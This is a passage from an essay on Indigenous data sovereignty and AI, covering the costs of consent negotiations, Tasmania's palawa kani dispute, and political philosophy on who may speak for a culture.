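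Proposals made in 2026 go further. According to 1News' *HRC calls for human rights-centred, Te Tiriti-based approach to AI* (2026), the New Zealand Human Rights Commission's *AI and Digital Technologies* (2026) calls for Māori data sovereignty and the Treaty to be central to how the country develops and governs AI. In the article for the United Nations, the two researchers want the law to require Indigenous data sovereignty, with consent at every stage from design to revision and Indigenous members on the bodies that audit AI systems. They do not speak for the UN.

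None of this binds developers yet, and legal protection in New Zealand may weaken. The New Zealand Human Rights Commission's *What the Treaty clause review means for Māori and Aotearoa New Zealand* describes a government programme to remove or replace references to the Treaty's principles in 19 statutes. If the programme goes ahead, Māori could have fewer laws to cite when they ask a public body to protect their data.

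Pine and the two language organisations instead give communities ten questions to put to technology companies, including whether qualified speakers review a model before its release and how the company checks that those speakers have a mandate from their community. They also advise communities to consider restricting public access to some or all of their language data. That advice makes sense given the state of the law, but restricting access makes a language harder to find not only for web crawlers but also for people with family ties to the community, such as a member's grandchild in another city.

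### The cost of asking thousands of peoples

A developer might accept all of this in principle and still object that it can't negotiate with every people on Earth. The table gives a rough estimate of what negotiating with 5,000 peoples would involve. The costs per agreement are assumptions, meant to cover lawyers for both sides, travel, translation and a payment to the people.

| | Low | Middle | High |
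|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed cost of one agreement | $20,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Cost of 5,000 agreements | $100 million | $500 million | $2.5 billion |
| Assumed company staff time for one agreement | 1 month | 3 months | 1 year |
| Staff time for 5,000 agreements | 417 years | 1,250 years | 5,000 years |

The middle figure is a third of what Anthropic agreed to pay over pirated books, so a large developer could afford it, though a university or a start-up couldn't. Time is a more serious obstacle. At the middle estimate, 100 negotiators would need more than twelve years, and by then the company would have replaced its models many times.

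The burden on the peoples may be worse. If ten developers each wanted an agreement, a council that represents 650 people would have to conduct ten negotiations, each with a company that has a large legal staff. The Algonquian project did not even have time to answer requests for permission. A rule that requires developers to ask permission could therefore overwhelm the peoples it is meant to protect.

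Developers don't need 5,000 agreements. If permission is due only for a people's voice, confidences or recordings, a chatbot that describes a people from published sources doesn't need an agreement. A company that wants to build a synthetic voice can start with the peoples that want one. It doesn't have to offer a thousand languages at once, and Duncan and colleagues suspect that the race to do so serves technologists' egos more than it helps speakers. The company would leave out a people's recordings until it had an agreement, which is easy to do before training.

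Waiting is also a risk, because a people that would happily accept a mediocre recogniser now may be a low priority for every company, and its last fluent speakers are getting older. But Pine warns that companies demonstrate their tools in English and seldom explain that, for almost every kind of AI tool, similar quality isn't yet feasible in any Indigenous language. Before deciding whether to wait, a people should ask for a demonstration in its own language.

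Peoples can also negotiate together. Running Wolf suggests an Indigenous data cooperative, which would pay communities for their data and speed up research. Music collecting societies already work in a similar way, selling radio stations the right to play millions of songs without contacting each composer. A cooperative could offer standard terms for ordinary uses and let each people set its own terms for voices and sacred material. It would need a way for members to leave, because otherwise an outside body would still be making decisions about their data that they couldn't refuse.

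Shared tools would also reduce the work. Hill reports that Te Hiku has discussed sharing its technology with other Indigenous communities, and that Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place in Wairarapa, is exploring how to bring back data about its land and water and host it on that land. A people with its own servers and a standard contract can answer a developer in weeks. Servers and a contract don't help where no organisation can sign for the people, or where two organisations both say they can.

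## Who may speak for a culture: the palawa kani dispute

In Tasmania, the island state south of the Australian mainland, several organisations say they speak for Aboriginal people. One of them, the Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre, rebuilt an Aboriginal language called palawa kani (written without capitals) and expects outsiders to ask before using it. In 2012 the Centre asked Wikipedia to remove its article on the language, and Wikipedia's owner refused. Other Aboriginal organisations on the island don't accept the Centre's authority over language either.

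### How the Centre rebuilt a language

Nobody alive grew up speaking an original Tasmanian language. There may have been between eight and sixteen of these languages, according to the Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre's *About palawa kani, the language of Tasmanian Aborigines*. The surviving material consists of word lists by more than twenty European recorders, songs that Fanny Cochrane Smith recorded in 1899, and some two hundred words, phrases and scraps of song that families remembered into the twentieth century. Too little survived of any single language to revive it, so participants in community workshops in 1993 and 1994 settled on one language drawn from all of them.

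To recover a word, the Centre's language workers collect every recorded spelling and write out the possible pronunciations in a phonetic alphabet. They judge which recorders were reliable and where each speaker came from, then write the most likely sound in an alphabet designed for palawa kani. They also compare translations. The surgeon Joseph Milligan recorded five versions of "yah! tahwattya" at Wybalenna, a settlement where Aboriginal people were dying of introduced diseases. He translated only one as a greeting and the others as "woe's me", "cough" or "catarrh". The Centre concludes that the speakers were saying something like "hello, I'm sick". Some people use the phrase as a greeting because an old list translates it as one, and a chatbot trained on such lists could do the same.

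### The request to Wikipedia

The Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre's *Policy and Protocol for Use of palawa kani Aboriginal Language* (2019) lets anyone use the Centre's place names. Tasmanian Aboriginal people may also use the rest of the language for their own purposes without asking. Everyone else must apply to use it, stating the purpose and audience, and only the Aboriginal community can get the dictionaries. In Global Voices' *The Internet Presents Opportunities and Challenges for Revitalizing Tasmania's Aboriginal Language* (2017), the language programme's coordinator, Annie Reynolds, said the public should wait "until Aborigines themselves are familiar and competent with it". She was concerned that a keen linguistics student might otherwise soon be correcting Aboriginal parents' grammar.

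The Centre sent its request in July 2012 to the Wikimedia Foundation, the American non-profit that runs Wikipedia. The Foundation said the Centre was claiming copyright over the entire language, according to Computerworld's *Monkey selfie, aboriginal language among Wikipedia copyright takedown requests*. In Language Magazine's *Wikipedia Rejects Copyright Claims to palawa kani*, the Foundation says that "copyright law simply cannot be used to stop people from using an entire language", or from discussing it. It thought such a broad claim would have chilled free speech and harmed research and education.

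Reynolds described the complaint differently, telling Global Voices that the page was "completely unauthorised", that most of it was incorrect, and that some of it came from materials the Centre had given out in the community. If an editor had copied paragraphs from a teaching booklet, copyright could have covered those paragraphs, and the Foundation's point about entire languages would not have addressed that. To correct any errors, editors would need to cite a published source, but the Centre keeps its dictionaries private. There was no legal remedy for the lack of authorisation.

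The Foundation refused every general request to remove or alter content between July 2012 and June 2014, according to ITPro's *Wikipedia has rejected all requests to remove/alter content since 2012*, which lists copyright requests separately. The Centre therefore had little chance of success unless it presented its complaint, which was about authority rather than copyright, as a copyright claim.

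The Foundation was right to keep the article. A copyright in the whole language would have let the Centre stop anyone from writing about it, including Aboriginal people who dislike palawa kani. But Wikipedia could still have considered the Centre's complaints about the article's content.

Wikimedia Australia has since gone further. In *Respecting First Nations knowledge on Wikimedia platforms* (2026), the chapter announced a guide in which Terri Janke and Company, an Indigenous-owned law firm, asks contributors to consider who has the "cultural authority" to tell a story. The chapter's board, staff and funded projects must follow the guide, but it is only a recommendation for Wikipedia's volunteer editors. The chapter is still asking the public what authority communities should have in a dispute. It also notes that AI developers train language models on Wikipedia, so a mistake in the article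 can reach people who never open it.

### Whether other Tasmanian groups accept the Centre's authority

Some Aboriginal people accept the Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre's role as the body responsible for palawa kani. The Aboriginal tourism venture wukalina Walk, in *writing about us*, repeats the Centre's statement that people inside and outside the community acknowledge this role. The venture's page *our language* asks readers to respect the decision to keep the dictionary from the general public. The state also accepts the Centre's role, at least in schools. Aboriginal Education Services' *palawa kani FAQ Sheet Guide* (2025) tells education staff to get permission through the Centre before giving a garden, building or team a palawa kani name.

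Most of the organised opposition comes from the Tasmanian Regional Aboriginal Communities Alliance, and the dispute is mainly about place names. Tasmania began putting Aboriginal names on official maps under a 2012 policy, and Mount Wellington, above Hobart, became kunanyi / Mount Wellington. The Tasmanian Department of Premier and Cabinet's *Issue 1*, part of a later review of the policy, says that only the Centre could propose such names. In the department's *Issue 4*, all ten respondents to one question wanted other Tasmanian languages to inform the names as well. One said it would have been more supportive if the Centre had consulted it about developing palawa kani. Another submitter found the use of palawa kani for place names offensive because it was directed by "a western linguistic construct".

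The ten weren't a fair sample of Aboriginal opinion. Some respondents to the review were local councils or non-Aboriginal bodies, and the Centre didn't make a submission. Six Aboriginal organisations made submissions, and four of them broadly supported or repeated what the Alliance had said, according to the Tasmanian Department of Premier and Cabinet's *Executive Summary*.

The Centre's chief executive, Heather Sculthorpe, replied to the critics in Tasmanian Times that nobody had spoken a local language for about 150 years, so what the regional groups call their languages are only colonists' word lists. She added that the Centre already prefers a word from the area where a place lies, if the records contain one. For the Mersey River it uses tulaminakali, which the colonial official George Augustus Robinson wrote down while travelling there with two people from the region. A rival name, paranaple,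 comes from a list that doesn't record where the word originated. Patsy Cameron, then co-chair of the Alliance, had suggested that it might be the name of another part of the river. In other cases the two sides disagree only about spelling. Cameron calls the North Esk River Lukekeller and the Centre calls it laykila, but both names go back to the same entry by Robinson. Spelling still matters to some of the critics. In Right Now's *Renaming N-word Rock*, someone who worked with Cameron on the names says that a word loses its whole concept if its spelling changes.

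The Centre seems to have the better evidence about the Mersey, but that doesn't show that it represents the people who live beside the river. An outside linguist with a better method could claim to have better evidence than the Centre, and the Centre would rightly reply that accuracy doesn't give the linguist authority. Rodney Dillon, another co-chair of the Alliance, told SBS News in *'We've seen disrespect and ignorance'* that "we're not all under palawa kani". He said people wanted to keep the language of their own area, even though only a little of it survives.

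In 2019 the state government let more groups take part (The Japan Times, 2019). Reynolds told The Examiner (*dual naming discontent as government expands policy*) that the government was courting "marginal groups" and trying to "play different groups off against each other". Sculthorpe later complained that all three Aboriginal members of the group advising on names belonged to Cameron's organisation, which had proposed 8 of the 17 names under consideration. In 2021 the government approved 15 new names. The Centre told SBS News that none was in palawa kani, and it refused to offer any more words.

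The two sides' positions have partly reversed since the years when only the Centre could propose names. In March 2026 the Alliance, which then represented six organisations, said the state was consulting it more actively about a new heritage law. The Centre said Aboriginal people were being "completely shut out" (Morse, 2026, *Consultation with Alliance on Aboriginal Heritage Act progresses*).

Neither side cites a survey of Tasmanian Aboriginal people. Sculthorpe writes that "thousands" accept the Centre as the language body, while about 30,000 Tasmanians identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander in the 2021 census. Surveying a random sample to find out how many accept it would be difficult because the organisations also disagree about who is Aboriginal. Sculthorpe objects to a state policy that, by her account, requires people only to declare formally that they believe they have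 Aboriginal ancestors. The Tasmanian Regional Aboriginal Communities Alliance (2022) wants to use that policy to decide who can vote for the Aboriginal Land Council. The Alliance says one faction took over the council, which holds returned land. The Lia Pootah Aboriginal Corporation says a 1995 report effectively ended its official recognition.

| Question | The Centre's language programme | The Wikipedia article |
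|---|---|---|
| Who defines the group? | The Centre, which sees one statewide community; the Alliance sees several regional ones | Whoever edits the page |
| Who chose the questions and categories? | Community meetings in the 1990s and the Centre's language workers | Editors, under Wikipedia's rules on sources |
| Who agreed to each use? | Members use the language freely; others apply to the Centre | The Centre did not agree |
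| Who controls the data? | The Centre holds the dictionaries; the colonial word lists are public | Anyone may copy the text under an open licence |
| Who can correct or withdraw the result? | The Centre can revise a word or refuse a request | Anyone can edit with a published source; the Centre could not have the page removed |

### Leaders who silence their own members

A developer who wanted to ask "the community" about palawa kani would first have to choose which organisation to ask. The Alliance can at least write submissions, but many of the people whom leaders overlook have no organisation of their own.

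The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin raised this worry in her 1997 essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* She argued that defenders of group rights treat a culture as one thing, although its men and women often have different interests in it. A group's negotiators tend to be older men, and much of what they defend concerns marriage, children and the home. Okin wanted women, and young women in particular, to participate fully in any negotiation over group rights. Families that moved to another country two generations ago should participate too. A developer that consults only a council is as likely to miss them as it is to miss the dissenters whom random sampling can reach.

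Membership rules can do the same damage. The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar discusses Julia Martinez, a member of Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico who married a Navajo man. Their children grew up in the pueblo and spoke its language, but a 1939 rule denied them membership, though it admitted the children of men who married outsiders. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that federal courts couldn't hear Martinez's claim against the pueblo. Shachar argues more generally that when a state protects a group's authority, it may leave some members vulnerable to that authority.

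Seyla Benhabib, another political philosopher, objects to treating a culture as a unit. She describes a culture as a conversation across generations in which members disagree, so an outsider who accepts one official account has taken a side. She would let groups govern themselves only if members have equal rights, choose whether to identify with the group, and can leave. A chatbot that guessed a user's ethnicity from their name and answered accordingly would deny them the choice of whether to identify with that group.

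The usual reply draws on a distinction the philosopher Will Kymlicka made in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) between *external protections*, which shield a group from the decisions of the larger society, and *internal restrictions*, which limit the freedom of the group's own members. He argued that liberals can support the first and should generally oppose the second. A tribe that refuses to let a company clone its elders' voices is using an external protection. If it demanded that chatbots never quote a member who criticises the council, it would be imposing an internal restriction.

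Most of the Centre's policy is acceptable under Kymlicka's distinction, because it restricts outsiders and lets Aboriginal people use the language freely. A less clear case is the condition that outsiders who get permission must not use palawa kani together with "inauthentic forms of the language". A council that wanted a sign with phrases from both palawa kani and a regional group would probably have to leave one out. A rule that applies to outsiders may therefore also keep a rival Aboriginal group's words off the sign.

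Kymlicka's distinction also depends on knowing who belongs to the group. If the Centre doesn't accept someone as Aboriginal, it can refuse her the dictionary and consider this a protection against outsiders, while she considers it a restriction on a member. Okin had another doubt, that families enforce much of women's inequality in private, so it doesn't appear in formal rules.

Still, handing the decision to outsiders has not been safer for women. Until 1985, Canada's Indian Act took Indian status away from women who married men without it, while men with status could pass it to their wives. It is better to make a people's authority accountable to more of its members than to remove it. A developer can ask who took part in a decision, including whether women and younger members did, and can quote dissenting members by name. It shouldn't reject a council's refusal just because some members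 would have said yes, since some people disagree with nearly every decision a government makes.

### The freedom to describe

Even a perfectly democratic council would face the objection that outsiders have their own reasons to describe a culture. They study it, live next to it, marry into it or think that one of its practices is cruel. In *Who Owns Native Culture?* (2003), the anthropologist Michael Brown took Indigenous complaints about misuse seriously but argued against turning cultures into a kind of property, because somebody would have to enforce the boundaries between them and peoples would need a licence for ideas they have always borrowed from one another. He preferred negotiated agreements about particular sites, images and records.

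The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah questions the link between a people and its heritage. His example is the Nok sculptures, made more than two thousand years ago in what is now Nigeria. Their makers had never heard of Nigeria, so it's hard to see how the sculptures could belong to Nigerians as the makers' heirs. He thinks people can also feel connected to an object their own ancestors had nothing to do with, simply because human beings made it.

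The history of palawa kani unexpectedly supports this objection. Most of the language survives because Europeans wrote it down without asking a council for permission. If the last speakers had been able to refuse and had done so, their descendants would have had far less to rebuild from. But Robinson collected his words while he was helping to remove those speakers from their land, so he is a poor example of harmless curiosity. His lists are indispensable now because colonisation destroyed the ordinary way of passing on the language.

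That history is also the best reply to Brown and Appiah, because outsiders' descriptions of a people have often helped the outsiders rule them. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, writes that anthropologists developed their most influential concepts largely in the service of colonial administration, and imposed categories on communities that had no part in writing them. She compares today's AI developers to the anthropologists of 1920, confident in their methods and largely unaware of what their classifications do to people. Her remedy includes giving affected communities more authority over interpretation.

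The reply shows that outsiders ought to listen and can't assume that their account is innocent, but not that they need permission to write. Schmer-Galunder also says that anthropology has spent much of the past century facing its failures, and it did so partly because critics were free to describe the discipline and its subjects differently. If a people may refuse only the use of its voice, confidences and recordings, most of what Brown and Appiah want to protect remains free. A historian can publish on Tasmanian languages, and a chatbot can summarise the book. But the public can't fully check the Centre's reconstructions. A linguist who suspects that the Centre has reconstructed a word badly can consult Robinson's journals, but needs the Centre's agreement to see the full dictionary.

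### Groups that nobody can sign for

Loose groups such as Southerners have no equivalent of a tribal council, and neither do the Roma, who live in dozens of countries and have many associations that often disagree. If respect required a group's consent, a developer could never respect these groups. The developer might instead get consent from whichever association responded first and call that community approval.

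Powerful groups could also misuse the claim that members of a culture should define how others represent it. A culture ministry, for example, could use it to tell a developer that, out of respect for the nation, its chatbot mustn't mention how the police treat a minority. Unlike the Roma, the ministry has a budget and lawyers. The minority needs outsiders to be free to speak about how it is treated.

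The best reply is to separate what every group is owed from what only groups with a body that can decide for them can exercise. A Southerner is as much an authority on her own commitments as a Havasupai elder is, so a developer shouldn't attribute views to her that she hasn't expressed, and it should correct errors when people point them out. Since nobody can agree or refuse for her whole group, the developer can quote named people, describe disagreements, and avoid writing "we" on the group's behalf. The ministry does have such a body, but it wants control over more than its own voice and records, including what a chatbot says about the police and about a minority that never appointed it.

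This leaves loosely organised groups with less protection than well-organised ones, which seems unfair to peoples whose institutions a colonial power destroyed. A developer could help by paying for meetings or translation, but it would then be choosing which organisation to strengthen. The Centre accuses the Tasmanian government of doing that.

### Engelmann and Susser against accuracy as the standard

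These objections all concern who should decide how a group is portrayed. In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) argue that developers also misunderstand what makes a portrayal good. They criticize the survey studies' method of scoring models by how closely the models' answers matched a group's. They accept that inaccuracy is often a sign that something is wrong, but they think accuracy can't be the standard, for three reasons.

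Engelmann and Susser's first point is that an accurate portrayal can help keep people in a low position. They cite Safiya Noble's finding that image searches for "doctors" returned mostly men and searches for "nurses" mostly women. The results roughly matched the American workforce, but they also reinforced the idea that medicine is for men. A developer could deliberately show more women doctors, though this would reduce reliability and trust somewhat. Engelmann and Susser don't say which approach is right, but they say an accuracy score can't settle it, because the question is how the pictures affect women's standing.

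The second reason is that someone has to decide what counts as accurate for a group. Developers increasingly invite communities to take part, which at least shows that somebody chose that standard. But developers usually still control who takes part, what participants may discuss and whether their views change the model. If a developer held a workshop on palawa kani, the guest list would largely determine whether the model learned tulaminakali or paranaple.

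Finally, the target is unstable. Groups overlap, members disagree about what their symbols mean, and people migrate and change their minds. To turn this into something a computer can optimise, a developer must average the disagreements, weight them, or build several versions of the model. Each choice favours some members' account. The common method of training on human ratings reduces even a varied panel's judgments to a single numerical reward. A model that reproduced this target perfectly would keep representing the culture as it stood when the panel met, and members might feel pressure to conform to a picture they had never accepted.

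The third argument applies to self-definition as much as to external measurement. The Centre's alphabet and dictionary are fixed targets too, and a regional group may feel that they settle something that should stay open. The harm is smaller if the community can revise its account, as it can with a dictionary. The argument is also overstated for some peoples. Engelmann and Susser write that contemporary societies make it impossible to say precisely where one group ends and another begins. That is true of the Portuguese or the young, but less so of the Havasupai, who have a register of members.

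### Fraser's test of equal participation

Engelmann and Susser propose replacing accuracy with a standard that the political philosopher Nancy Fraser calls *parity of participation*. Under her standard, social arrangements are just if they let all adult members of society "interact with one another as peers". People need enough material resources to participate, and institutions and norms must not treat some people as worth less than others. A norm can do this by exaggerating a group's differences or by leaving those differences unacknowledged. Correcting a portrayal may therefore be only half the remedy for people who also lack money or work.

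The test applies both between groups and within them. Between groups, people who demand recognition must show that the dominant culture's values deny them equal standing. A law that bars same-sex couples from marriage fails the test, as does a demand by white supremacists, whose self-esteem could recover only if others lost their standing. Within a group, members must show that what they want recognised doesn't subordinate some of them. A religious minority can't use the test to defend a practice that makes women unequal. This second requirement builds Okin's worry into the standard and explains why the culture ministry's demand fails.

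In Tasmania, the claim for Aboriginal names passes the test between groups fairly easily. Generations of Tasmanians were taught that the island's Aboriginal people had died out, which is an extreme refusal to acknowledge a group. Official names in a language that children now learn make that belief harder to hold. There is also a reasonable case for withholding the dictionary for a time, because people can hardly take part as equals in discussions of their own language if strangers learn it first.

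Removing the Wikipedia article is much harder to justify on these grounds. Readers learn from an accurate article that Tasmanian Aboriginal people exist and have a language, which probably helps the community's standing. An article with many errors may harm that standing, but the remedy is to correct the errors. Deletion would also have removed a place where Aboriginal critics of palawa kani could express their view.

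The naming process does worse within the group, because when only the Centre could propose names, members of the regional groups had less say over the rivers they lived beside. The Centre answers that its meetings were open and that the groups never came. That weakens their complaint, but people can reasonably want to propose a name without going through an organisation they distrust. If Sculthorpe's account is right, the revised process also has a fault, because members of one organisation were advising on names it had proposed. A process that better met Fraser's test would let every Aboriginal group propose names, publish the evidence for each, and keep proposers out of decisions on their own proposals.

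The Tasmanian case also exposes a weakness in Fraser's test. Fraser insists that nobody can apply it as a calculation, so people have to argue in public about whether an arrangement treats them as peers. Engelmann and Susser conclude that we must decide these questions "collectively, as equals". But people whose standing is in doubt aren't yet equals in that argument. In Tasmania, a government minister makes the final decision on names, and most of the minister's voters aren't Aboriginal. Fraser's test works well for judging what a people asks for, but it needs some rule about who decides while the parties are still unequal.

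### The version that survives

The claim still holds in the narrow form that the argument from respect supported. A people may refuse the use of its voice, confidences and recordings, but it can't forbid others to describe it. The Tasmanian dispute shows that some refusals need more authority than others. An organisation can withhold its own work without representing everyone. The Centre may refuse to give a company its dictionaries even if half the island's Aboriginal people reject the Centre's leadership, because its workers compiled them and members shared their families' words with it. It would need a much wider mandate to stop the same company from helping a regional group build an app from Robinson's lists.

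Speaking in a people's name needs the widest mandate. At present, nobody could license a chatbot to say "we Tasmanian Aboriginal people" without overruling someone. A developer could build a palawa kani voice if the Centre agreed and the developer described the voice as the Centre's. The chatbot doesn't need to choose a representative to answer a simple question, such as what the Mersey River's Aboriginal name is. It can say that the Centre uses tulaminakali and explain why, and add that others have proposed paranaple on weaker evidence.

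Indigenous peoples have a stronger case than most other groups. Many have governments that can refuse consent, and they governed themselves before the states that now surround them existed. Article 33 of the UN Declaration recognises their right to determine their own membership, and Article 44 guarantees the Declaration's rights equally to men and women. Colonists also took much of the material outsiders now hold about them. Some other peoples can make part of this case. Catalonia, for instance, has a parliament that could set terms for recordings in its archives. But Catalans have published so much about themselves that a developer can easily find their own account, which is rarely true of a people of a few hundred.

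This political standing belongs to a people, but that doesn't settle which organisation may exercise it. Unlike the Havasupai Tribal Council, the Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre governs no territory, and its rivals don't accept its view of who is Aboriginal. The Alliance has asked for new Land Council elections with a broader electorate, and an elected body could in principle speak for everyone. But as long as the two sides disagree about who may vote, the losing side can dispute the result because of who voted.
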